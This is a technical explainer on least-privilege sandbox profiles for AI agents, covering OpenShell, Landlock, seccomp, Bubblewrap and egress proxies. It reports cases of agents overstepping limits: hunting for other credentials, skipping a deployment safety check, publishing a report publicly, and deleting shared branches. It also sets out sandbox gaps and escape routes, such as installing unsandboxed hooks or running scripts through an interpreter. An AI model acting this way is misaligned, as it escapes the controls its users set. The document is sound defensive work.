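# Least-privilege sandbox profiles for AI agents: allowlists for files, networks and devices, and what they leave open

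## What a least-privilege profile is and why agents are given one

A least-privilege profile lists the files, network destinations and devices that a program may use, and the operating system refuses everything else. Engineers have confined mail servers and web browsers in this way for decades. They now do the same with AI agents, which are language models that use tools, above all a shell, to act on a computer over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on a developer's own machine, are two well-known examples.

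An agent works in a loop, which Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues describe in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A program called the runtime sends the model a list of messages containing the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text. If that text contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a step limit. Nobody can review the sequence of commands beforehand, because the model produces it during the run and the output of one command can shape the next. That output is often text the agent has just fetched from the internet, as *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026) points out, published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source infrastructure.

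When the runtime executes a command, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which carries out or refuses every program's requests for files, network and hardware) treats the command as a process that belongs to whoever started the agent. Common operating systems decide access by account, so the agent can open that person's private keys, mail and unrelated projects. This is an old complaint about ordinary software. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only a window, mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but runs with all the user's authority and could search the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

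Their second example shows why the habit is hard to drop. The Unix copy command, `cp`, receives two file names as plain text and must open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The command `cat` can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, and then it needs no other file rights. An agent is harder to restrict than `cp` because the user gives it a sentence and the model picks the file names as it works. Giving it exactly the right files would require knowing them in advance. A profile is a coarser substitute that limits the model to a set of files it may pick from.

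### Permission rather than exclusion

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which matter most here. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system denies access unless a rule permits it. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object.

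The second principle is the choice between an allowlist, which names what a program may use, and a denylist, which names what it may not. Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug in a web shop. A denylist might cover the directories where she keeps her login keys and cloud credentials, while an allowlist would cover the shop's source code and the system's libraries. A month later she installs a database client that saves its password in a new file in her home directory. With the denylist, the agent can read that file, and she has no reason to notice because nothing malfunctions. The allowlist blocks the file without her having to change anything. If she leaves a directory that the shop's tests need off the allowlist, the tests fail on the first run and she adds it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred permission lists because a mistake in one tends to show up quickly as a refusal, while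 a mistake in an exclusion list tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use.

Complete mediation matters for agents because they can do the same thing in many ways. An agent can read a file with its built-in reading tool, with `cat`, with three lines of Python or with a program it has just compiled. A check inside the reading tool covers only the first. Written instructions to the model are weaker still because, as Pirch and colleagues observe, only the model applies them and later text can override them. All these ways of reading a file end in a system call, a program's request to the kernel, so the kernel is the natural place for the check.

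### Needed, granted and reachable

Three sets help in judging any profile. The needed set, N, is what the task requires. The granted set, G, is what the profile lists. The reachable set, R, is what the agent can affect directly or through something in G.

The first two can differ in two ways. Anything in G but not in N is surplus, which adds risk without helping the task. The second error is leaving something in N out of G, which makes the task fail. This happens in NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime for sandboxed agents. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default profile fully covers Claude Code but doesn't cover Codex at all, so if a user starts Codex without writing a custom profile, the sandbox denies its calls to its own model. Other cases take longer to diagnose. For example, NVIDIA describes terminal programs such as `tmux` failing when the directory `/dev/pts` isn't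 writable, with an error about forking that doesn't name the directory.

Of the two errors, a missing grant gets far more attention than a surplus one, because it stops work and appears in a log, while a surplus grant leaves no trace until something uses it. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a cycle of starting the sandbox, watching the log for denials, editing the profile, loading the new version and watching again. Each edit responds to a denial, and a denial can only lead someone to add an entry, so G will grow over time unless something else prompts people to remove entries.

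R is harder to see than G and can be larger. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do to objects it can access directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read it, although no access list mentions him. Similarly, an agent with permission to contact a build server has authority to cause whatever that server will do on request. Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The difference is awkward for agents because whoever writes a profile specifies G, while the possible damage depends on R.

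### A short profile, line by line

OpenShell's format is easy to read. The project is open source, and NVIDIA donated it to CNCF in November 2026. The profile below would suit the agent repairing the web shop if the shop's code is in `/sandbox` and the bug reports are on a company server.

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /dev/urandom]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp, /dev/null]
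landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
network_policies:
  bug_reports:
    endpoints:
      - host: tracker.example.org
        port: 443
        enforcement: enforce
        protocol: rest
        rules:
          - allow:
              path: "/projects/shop/**"
              method: GET
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The `version` line identifies the format. The `read_only` list contains the directories that hold programs, libraries and system settings, which the agent can use but not alter. This restriction protects the rest of the profile because, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns, an agent with write access to system paths could replace programs or change which servers the machine trusts. The `read_write` list contains the project, a scratch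 directory and `/dev/null`. `/dev/null` is a device node, a special file through which programs communicate with a driver, so the path lists also govern devices. The agent cannot access any path that is on neither list. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* adds some guards against careless authors, including a rule that rejects a profile making the whole file tree writable.

Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process irrevocably limit its own access and that of its children, enforces those two lines. It can only take rights away, so listing `/etc` doesn't let the agent read a file there that ordinary Unix permissions already block. The value `hard_requirement` stops the sandbox from starting if the kernel lacks Landlock or a listed path won't open.

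The `process` lines run the agent under an unprivileged account, and OpenShell rejects any profile that requests root, the administrator account. OpenShell also automatically applies seccomp, a kernel feature that permits or refuses system calls based on their number and simple arguments, with no line in the profile. It blocks calls such as those that mount file systems or inspect other processes. The filter is mostly a list of blocked calls, so even a profile built on allowlists contains a denylist.

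The network section lets one program, `curl`, contact one host on one port, and only to make GET requests, which fetch data, under one path. The rule is enforced by an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that carries the agent's outgoing traffic and checks each destination. A connection is allowed only if its host and program both match the same block. The section needs no entry for the agent's model if the operator uses OpenShell's own routing, which intercepts requests to a reserved address and adds the provider's key outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it.

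Two of these lines are easy to leave out. Without `hard_requirement`, OpenShell defaults to `best_effort`, which starts the sandbox even on a kernel without Landlock, with a warning but no Landlock limits on files. Without `enforcement: enforce`, the proxy logs requests that break the method and path rules but still forwards them, though it blocks hosts that the profile doesn't list. There are practical reasons for both defaults. NVIDIA, for example, recommends the logging mode as a first stage, so that untested rules don't interrupt the agent's work. But both defaults conflict with the principle of fail-safe defaults, because an author who forgets either line gives the agent more access than intended, and the task still runs normally.

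The file, Landlock and process sections are fixed once the sandbox exists, and changing them means destroying it and creating another. The network section can change while the agent runs, because the proxy that enforces it is a separate program that can load new rules at any time, whereas a process can't undo its own Landlock limits. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to a human operator, whose approval adds a lasting entry to that sandbox's profile. If the operator approves many requests over a long session, the agent's permissions may end up rather different from those in the file someone reviewed at the start.

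The notation for profiles is changing as well. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open policy language. One attraction is that a program can always determine how two Cedar policies compare, for instance whether a new version permits something that the old one refused.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and overreach

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions by agents: honest mistakes, prompt injection, overeagerness, and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. These give three reasons to confine an agent, because the last two count as one. In both, the agent pursues a goal past the limits set for it.

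The most obvious reason to restrict an agent is that it can make mistakes. In one case from the company's internal log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job whose name looked most similar, which could have been someone else's.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool output that the model takes as an instruction. Pirch and colleagues doubt that anyone will make language models resistant to it in the foreseeable future, and they treat the model as an entirely untrusted user whose requests the system must check. Recent test results are more encouraging. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's automated review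 on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's own automated review and 19.03% with full access. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tunes them against the model in use may succeed more often. A least-privilege profile is justified even if injection rarely succeeds, because the success rate is not reliably zero for every model someone might run.

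Unlike the other risks, overreach can happen without any hostile intent. An agent in Anthropic's log met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another saw a deployment fail its safety check and retried with the option that skips the check. A third, described in Anthropic's August 2026 post, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and started publishing it on a public code-sharing site instead. Each agent was solving a problem competently but ignored a boundary the user took for granted. When its 4.6 models were current, Anthropic wrote that it did not see models with goals of their own in practice, though it tests every release for them.

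A profile works the same way in all these cases: the kernel checks each request against a list, regardless of why the agent made it. This is a strength, but it also makes the profile blunt. The agent that went looking for credentials would find none if those files were outside its readable paths. Another agent in the same log, asked to "clean up old branches", tried to delete branches on the shared code server. An agent that has to publish its work needs write access to that server, so the profile will allow both deletions and ordinary updates unless its rules can distinguish them.

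File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that an agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and that an agent with open file access could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access. The post's claim that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is too strong. NVIDIA describes every allowed endpoint as a potential path for data to leave, and an agent with no allowed endpoints can't do much of the work people want from it.

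### From approving commands to fixing boundaries

The first safeguard in coding agents was asking the user for permission. Claude Code started out read-only and asked before it changed a file or ran most commands. In theory this is better than any fixed list, because a person can judge each action in context, but people stop reading the prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue.

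A controlled study by the company is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, who may refuse more often. That difference is less likely to explain why the refusal rate declined over a session.

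Many users had already dropped the safeguard by other means. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice also allows any shell command, because such a program can start other programs. The problem is with listing commands at all, since a command's name is a poor guide to which files and servers it will touch. A profile lists the files and servers directly.

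With fixed boundaries, the user decides once what the agent may touch, and the agent works within those limits without asking. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic's post describes the reduction as safe but gives no count of harmful actions before and after, so the safety case rests on the design of the boundary and the hope that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same approach at OpenAI, where Codex runs commands on the user's machine within file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

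Boundaries need upkeep, because each new capability requires another entry. Partly for that reason, Anthropic also built a second replacement for the prompt, called auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each risky action. In August 2026 it became the default on most of the company's subscription plans. In the study with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewing model can consider what the user meant, which a profile can't, but it will sometimes wrongly allow requests that a profile would always refuse, so it makes sense to run both.

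### Profiles beside containers and virtual machines

People often use "sandbox" for several different constructions. What separates them is mainly which kernel answers the agent's system calls.

| Construction | Kernel that answers the agent | What separates the agent from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's own | Limits on an ordinary process, which otherwise shares the host's files and network |
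| Container | The host's own | A private view of files, processes and network, with caps on memory and processor time |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A program that imitates a kernel and passes a smaller set of requests to the host | The imitation, plus the host's limits on that program |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | A separate kernel in a small virtual machine | Virtual hardware |

The last idea is as old as the principles. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an isolated virtual machine with its own processor, memory, storage and data streams. An agent generally needs a rarer kind of flaw to break out of the options further down the table, but those options generally take longer to start, use more memory or cause more trouble with hardware such as graphics processors.

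Any of these constructions can give an agent broad or narrow access. A microVM provides strong isolation, but it still exposes nearly everything worth stealing if it has an open internet connection and the developer's whole home directory attached. A process sandbox limited to two directories and one server exposes very little, even though its isolation is weaker. Some products combine these constructions. OpenShell commonly puts the agent in a container and then applies Landlock, seccomp and the proxy inside it, while Anthropic's local sandbox confines ordinary processes without a full container.

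## How the kernel enforces path allowlists and system-call filters

The path lists in the OpenShell profile take effect only when a launcher turns them into calls to Landlock, the kernel feature that refuses disallowed access. A process needs no administrator rights to use Landlock, according to the feature's page in the kernel documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026).

### Landlock in three steps

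For the agent repairing the web shop, the launcher's work comes down to a few lines, simplified here from the real C interface:

```text
handled = {read, list, write, truncate, create, delete, execute}
ruleset = create_ruleset(handled)

add_rule(ruleset, "/usr",     {read, list, execute})
add_rule(ruleset, "/sandbox", handled)

set_no_new_privs()
restrict_self(ruleset)
start_agent()
```

The launcher first declares which kinds of access the Landlock ruleset will handle. The kernel then refuses every declared kind unless a rule allows it, and Landlock doesn't restrict undeclared kinds. If the profile's author forgot to declare `truncate`, the agent could empty any file on the machine that its account may write to. Salaün chose this design for compatibility. If the kernel denied every kind of access that Landlock supports, each update that added a new kind could break programs that had worked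 before. The one exception is moving or linking a file into a different directory, which Landlock refuses by default even if the author doesn't declare it.

The launcher then adds rules, each of which attaches a set of rights to a directory and everything beneath it. The launcher has to open the directory to add a rule, so the directory must already exist, but the rule also covers files the agent creates there later.

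Before applying the ruleset, an ordinary process must set the `no_new_privs` flag, which stops it from gaining rights by starting a program that the system has marked to run as another user, such as root. Without the flag, a privileged program could run under restrictions it wasn't designed for, and someone might exploit this to misuse its privileges. The last call then applies the ruleset to the launcher. The agent and every process it starts inherit the restrictions, and no system call can remove them.

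A process can still add restrictions. Each further ruleset forms a new layer, up to a limit of 16, and an action needs the consent of all of them. For a file `f` and an action `a`, the rule is:

```text
allowed(f, a)  if, for every layer i,
                  a is not in handled_i, or
                  layer i has a rule (d, A) with f inside d and a in A
```

The ordinary Unix permissions must also allow the action. Within one layer, a single matching rule is enough to grant access, so no rule can exclude part of a directory that another rule has granted. If the shop keeps its payment password in `/sandbox/.env` and the profile makes `/sandbox` readable, no further rule will hide that file. Whoever writes the profile has to move the password or grant the subdirectories one by one. Salaün advises attaching rights as far down the directory tree as possible.

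An agent can't move a file from a read-only directory into a writable one to edit it there, because Landlock refuses any move that would give the agent more access to the file. A confined process also can't use the debugging interface to take control of an unconfined one. However, Landlock checks read and write permission only when a process opens a file, not at each use. Files the launcher already had open when it applied the ruleset therefore stay usable, so the launcher needs to close any that the agent shouldn't inherit.

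Many containers build their file tree with OverlayFS, which merges several directories into one view. Landlock treats the merged view and the directories behind it as unrelated trees, so a rule on one has no effect on the other. Rules for an agent inside a container should therefore use the paths the agent sees.

### What each version added and what is still missing

Landlock has gained features gradually since 2021, and the kernel reports a version number so launchers can check which ones it supports. Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)* matches versions 1 to 8 to kernel releases. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) added the right for named Unix sockets to Linux 7.1, Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) added UDP control to 7.2, and Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) added the combined `no_new_privs` option to 7.3.

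| Version | Linux release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Permission to move or link files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over device commands |
| 6 | 6.12 | Control over signals and abstract Unix sockets that lead outside the sandbox |
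| 7 | 6.15 | Options for logging refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying a ruleset to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Control over Unix sockets that have a file name |
| 10 | 7.2 | Control over UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same call as the ruleset |
| 12 | Documented in October 2026 | Control over capabilities and namespaces |

Landlock can't deny an access right that the running kernel doesn't support. On a kernel older than 6.2, for example, an agent can reduce a file in a "read-only" directory to zero bytes if its account has write permission there. The same profile can therefore protect less on one machine than on another. The kernel's release number doesn't reliably show which case applies, because distributors copy newer features into older kernels. According to the manual page, programs should check the Landlock version instead.

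Opinions differ on what a launcher should do on an old kernel. Salaün recommends dropping the unsupported rights and enforcing the rest, arguing that partial protection is better than none. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for agent code that refuses to start below version 6. Salaün's advice seems right for a general program such as an image viewer, which users would otherwise run with no limits. An agent is different because its operator may have stopped reading permission prompts, relying on the profile instead.

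Even the newest version can't restrict some file operations. The documentation lists several families of unrestricted calls, including `stat`, which returns a file's size and dates, `chmod` and `chown`, which change its permissions and owner, and `utime`, which changes its dates. If ordinary permissions allow it, an agent confined to `/sandbox` can check whether a file exists in the developer's home directory and how large it is. It can also change the permission bits on any file its account owns. The path list still stops it from reading or overwriting the contents of those files, which is the protection most people want.

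### The guarantee, term by term

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, write down what such a sandbox should guarantee. Their paper is about training a language model on shell tasks by reinforcement learning, which means running a great many commands that no person has read. Each command runs as a process that can write in one working directory, W. Let P be that process and all its descendants, S a fixed set of system paths, and T a time limit, which is 10 seconds in their experiments. The sandbox is meant to ensure:

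```text
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ S
net(P)    = ∅
time(P)   ≤ T
```

The first two lines fix the granted set G for files. Landlock enforces both, so their reliability depends on the ruleset and the kernel version. The first line is true of file contents but not of permissions and dates, for the reason just given. The specification grants rights to read, list, execute, write, create and remove inside W but doesn't mention truncation, which Landlock treats as separate from writing. If the ruleset doesn't handle truncation, the agent can empty files outside W and the guarantee fails. If the ruleset handles truncation but never grants it, the agent can't overwrite an existing file in W in the usual way, and ordinary tasks break. Salaün warns about this in the documentation and strongly recommends granting or withholding the two rights together.

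The first line, read literally, is also too strict for normal work, because shell scripts constantly discard output by writing it to `/dev/null`, which is outside W. Wang and Zheng found that Python, `make`, Node and a common test runner all ran unmodified in their sandbox, but only after they granted access to scratch paths such as `/tmp` and `/dev/null`.

The launcher enforces the third line without Landlock, by starting the command in a new network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no connection to the outside. This is dependable because the process has no interface to send anything through. But programs on the same machine can communicate through Unix sockets, and a network namespace doesn't hide sockets that have a file name, because they belong to the file tree. Landlock has been able to block connections to these sockets only since version 9. Without that block, `net(P)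 = ∅` is true of P's own connections, but a local service with internet access might still be in the reachable set R.

The time limit is enforced by a watchdog, an ordinary program outside the sandbox that kills the command's whole session (the group of processes started together) when time runs out. This is weaker than a kernel refusal because the watchdog doesn't kill a descendant process that has started its own session.

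The guarantee also covers only commands that have passed a text filter, which rejects patterns for recursive deletion and for programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls. Su and Wen need the filter because the four lines permit both, since deleting everything in W is a write inside W. But like any list of commands, a text filter is weak because the same deletion can be written in many ways. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock offers a sturdier solution. It can divert an agent's writes into a separate directory, so that the user can review the changes afterwards and then keep or discard them. It can also cap the number of processes and the amount of memory.

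### Private file trees and Seatbelt

Landlock blocks some requests to the existing file tree, whereas Bubblewrap, the Linux tool that Claude Code uses, gives the program a different tree. It starts the program in a new mount namespace, a private view of the file tree, with an empty root directory. It then attaches chosen directories to that root as read-only or writable bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a second place without copying it. If the program requests a path that isn't attached, the kernel returns a "no such file" error, where Landlock would cause a permission error. Programs often continue when a settings file is missing but stop at a permission error, so a private tree can cause fewer unexpected failures. It also hides the sizes and dates of files outside the attached directories, which Landlock can't do.

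A drawback is that the view is fixed at launch. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the consequences for the company's sandbox runtime, a package that applies the same isolation to any program. The runtime always forbids writing to certain project files, such as the scripts in `.git/hooks`, which Git later runs automatically, outside the sandbox. On Linux, it compiles the list of forbidden paths once, at launch. It reliably covers the top level of the project and makes a shallow search for copies of these files in subdirectories, but it misses any repository the agent creates or downloads during the session. Write permissions on Linux also apply only to paths that exist at launch.

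On macOS, the same package uses Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox. A Seatbelt profile is a list of rules that allow or deny operations on certain paths. The kernel checks the profile whenever a program attempts such an operation, so the rules also cover a repository that the agent creates mid-session. Seatbelt can also deny a path inside a directory that another rule allows, which gives the `.env` problem a simple solution. Rules apply to a file's real location, so a profile must name `/private/tmp` rather than `/tmp`, which is only a link to it.

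Setting up a private tree on Linux without root usually requires a user namespace. Inside it, an ordinary process holds all of root's capabilities, the separate powers that make up the administrator's authority. These powers apply only to resources belonging to the new namespace, but they let the process call kernel code that it otherwise couldn't, and that code may contain bugs. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has by default blocked bubblewrap from creating user namespaces, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* tells users to add an exception for it. Sandbox builders need user namespaces during setup but would rather the agent couldn't use them afterwards.

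Version 12 of Landlock lets a launcher build its private tree first and then apply a ruleset that forbids new namespaces, since a process can still use the namespaces it already belongs to. The order can't be reversed, because a process can't mount anything once Landlock restricts its files, so bubblewrap would fail inside it. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the July 2026 proposal for this version, notes that the kernel makes no capability check when a process creates a user namespace, so Landlock would be the only means of enforcement at that point.

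### Reading everything or reading from a list

All of these tools can limit reading as strictly as writing, but their users often choose not to. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide as of May 2026, a shell command in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only in the project directory but can read the whole computer, except for paths the user has denied. OpenShell's profile and Su and Wen's sandbox limit both reading and writing to listed paths.

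The default leaves reads open because they are hard to predict. A Python program that prints one line may open hundreds of files for libraries, language settings and time zones, and their locations vary by machine. Writes are fewer and mostly go to the project or a scratch directory. An author who lists only writable paths can have a working sandbox in a minute, and users are less likely to turn off a sandbox that is so quick to set up.

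The loose default leaves only the network rules to keep the developer's private keys secret. Even perfect network rules leave one route open, because the agent's model usually runs on someone else's servers. Anthropic notes that the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. The default is also a denylist for reading, so it has the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder identified.

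A compromise gets most of the benefit of both. Anthropic's guide gives this configuration for a project's settings file:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The profile hides the home directory, where most of a developer's secrets are, and then makes the project readable again. System directories, where most of the unpredictable reads happen, stay open. Some tools will still fail because they keep caches or settings in the home directory, and the profile's author must add those paths one at a time. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that works unattended on a machine with real credentials.

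The dot means the project only when these lines are in the project's own settings. In the user's personal settings, it means Claude Code's configuration directory, and the project stays hidden. For reads, an allowed path overrides a denied one, but in the sandbox runtime a write denial overrides a write permission. Claude Code also merges the lists from company, user and project settings, so no single file shows all of G. A company can switch off the merging for allowed reads.

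### What seccomp can see

Path rules only restrict system calls that involve a path, and the kernel has several hundred calls that a coding agent rarely or never needs. Seccomp lets a process install a small filter program that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter receives the call's number and its arguments as plain numbers, and its result determines whether the call goes ahead. Child processes inherit these filters, as they do Landlock rules.

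A filter can make many decisions using only the system call's number and the numeric values of its arguments. It can refuse every attempt to mount a file system because that call has its own number. It can also permit a call with some option flags and refuse it with others, if the flags are passed directly as an argument.

A system-call filter can't distinguish opening the project's readme from opening a private key. The program passes the file name as a pointer, the address in its memory where the name begins, and the filter can read that address but not what is stored there. The same limit affects calls that keep their options in memory. The older call `clone` takes its flags as a number, so a filter can stop it from creating a namespace. The newer `clone3` takes the address of a structure that contains the flags, so a filter has to allow or refuse the call as a whole. Landlock's namespace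 rules cover both calls.

A system-call filter can pause a call and notify a supervisor outside the sandbox, which reads the file name from the confined program's memory and answers. But if the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the name from memory again, and another thread of the confined program may have changed it by then. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. To deal with it, Wang and Zheng have Landlock enforce every rule about file paths, because Landlock runs inside the kernel and checks the file the kernel has actually found. For network connections, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the kernel never rereads the confined program's memory. When the supervisor needs to see the arguments of a new program, it first freezes every process that could alter them, and refuses the call if it can't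 freeze them all.

This division keeps the sandbox fast. Sandlock started in about 5 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, and the database Redis ran inside it at normal speed, within measurement error. Calls that go through the supervisor are slower. A short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but that delay is tiny compared with the time a request to a language model takes. The evidence for security is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the granted directories, and all ten results matched the policy. These checks show that the rules work as written in simple cases, but none tested the sandbox against someone trying to break out.

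Sandlock's filter, like OpenShell's, lists the system calls to block rather than those to allow, because an allowlist would be long and would need updating. A shell, a compiler and a package manager together use a large share of the kernel's calls, and which ones they use changes from release to release.

### Running code without executing a file

Landlock's execute right controls which files the kernel will start as programs, but not all the code an agent can run. Suppose a profile grants this right for `/usr` but not for `/sandbox`, and allows reading in both. The agent can't directly start a program it has downloaded into `/sandbox`, but it can start the Python interpreter in `/usr` and use it to run a script from `/sandbox`. The kernel checks only that the interpreter may be executed and the script may be read. Shells, Node and many build tools can run code from `/sandbox` in the same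 way. Shared libraries also need only the read right, because a running program loads them into its own memory.

Linux 6.14 introduced a call that lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether it may execute a given script. The protection works only with interpreters that make this call, so an agent that can write its own interpreter can avoid the check.

Checking the command line doesn't help much either. Wang and Zheng let the supervisor inspect each new program's arguments, but they call this a signal and rely on other rules for containment, since hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool. They suggest using it to notice a change of phase. For instance, when an agent has finished installing packages and starts the tests, the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

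Restricting the execute right is seldom worth much effort for a coding agent. Su and Wen grant it throughout the working directory, which is more or less necessary if the agent is to run the code it writes. The limits on files and connections confine the agent, and they apply equally to scripts, compiled programs and loaded libraries.

### Which processes a profile binds

Those limits apply to the process that set them and to any processes it later starts, including their descendants, but not to programs already running or started by a process outside this group. If an agent asks a background service to do something, the service acts with its own rights.

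A sandbox may cover only some of an agent product's processes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start. The tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages run outside it, in the main Claude Code process, which checks each path or domain against its own permission rules. Hooks and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers also run on the host, without any of the sandbox's restrictions. Hooks are commands the user has configured to run at set moments, and MCP servers are separate programs that offer the agent extra tools.

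Anthropic leaves the file tools out of the sandbox on the grounds that they don't run arbitrary code. This is reasonable, because a function that reads one file and returns the text is much easier to check than a shell. Leaving out a tool server is harder to justify, because it can be any program and the agent decides what to send it. If the sandbox stops the agent's shell from reading a directory but a tool server will read it on request, the directory is still in R.

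Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside it, so Anthropic suggests listing Docker as an exception. Claude may also retry a command unsandboxed when the sandbox makes it fail. This normally requires the user's permission, and an administrator can disable such retries. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended work.

The alternative is to put the whole agent inside the sandbox, as the sandbox runtime does, so that the file tools, hooks and tool servers face the same limits as the shell. But a single profile has to allow everything that any of these processes needs. It must allow connections to the model's provider and, for users who sign in with an account, to the sign-in servers, and it must make Claude Code's own configuration directory writable. Shell commands get all of these permissions too, although they don't need them.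 Write access to the configuration directory is the most worrying, because an agent could use it to install a hook or tool server that runs without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic advises denying writes to the files that make this possible.

An outer boundary, such as a container, can hold the whole agent while a stricter inner profile holds each shell command, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the two arrangements. Wang and Zheng go further and give the stages of a single task different profiles. In their example, one process can read a private data file and passes the contents through a pipe to a second process, which can't open the file itself. The same arrangement can deny network access to the stage that reads untrusted web pages, and deny private data to the stage that has network access. The kernel enforces this separation but doesn't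 inspect what goes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still choose what the second one receives.

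## Network allowlists: addresses, host names and individual requests

The kernel can check a file against a list of paths, but it can't check a connection against a list of websites. Landlock's network rules cover only port numbers, and a program that opens a connection gives the kernel a numeric address, not a name. Enforcing a list of permitted sites therefore requires software that can interpret host names and web requests. In most agent sandboxes, this software is the egress proxy, which runs where the agent can't tamper with it.

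### One request from the sandbox to the server

Suppose the agent repairing the web shop runs `curl` to fetch a bug report from `tracker.example.org`. In OpenShell, the sandbox has its own network namespace with a single virtual cable, which leads to an address on the host where the proxy listens. Environment variables tell `curl` to use the proxy, so `curl` connects there and asks for `tracker.example.org` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy then works through checks that NVIDIA describes, simplified here:

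```text
program p asks for host h on port n

if no block in the profile lists both (h, n) and p:   refuse
address = look_up(h)
if address is loopback or link-local:                 refuse
if address is private and no rule names h exactly:    refuse
if the block has request rules:
    decrypt the connection
    refuse any request whose method and path no rule allows
forward the rest
```

If the request passes, the proxy opens its own connection to the server and relays the bug report to `curl`. If the method or path breaks a rule, `curl` gets an error that describes the violation. The agent can read this error and report the problem instead of guessing at the cause.

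Other sandboxes connect to the proxy differently. Anthropic describes a container with no network connection, whose only way out is a Unix socket shared with a proxy on the host. A Firecracker microVM can use a virtual socket in the same way. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes the design at Vercel, a cloud hosting company. Vercel's host redirects every outgoing TCP connection and name lookup through a firewall, so programs in the microVM need no proxy settings.

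The proxy has to be the only route out, because some programs ignore proxy settings. Anthropic notes that `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git` use them but that Node's `fetch` function ignores them by default. If the sandbox also had an ordinary network connection, a Node script using `fetch` could bypass the allowlist even if nobody intended it to. With no other route, the script's request fails, and the developer may mistake the failure for a network fault.

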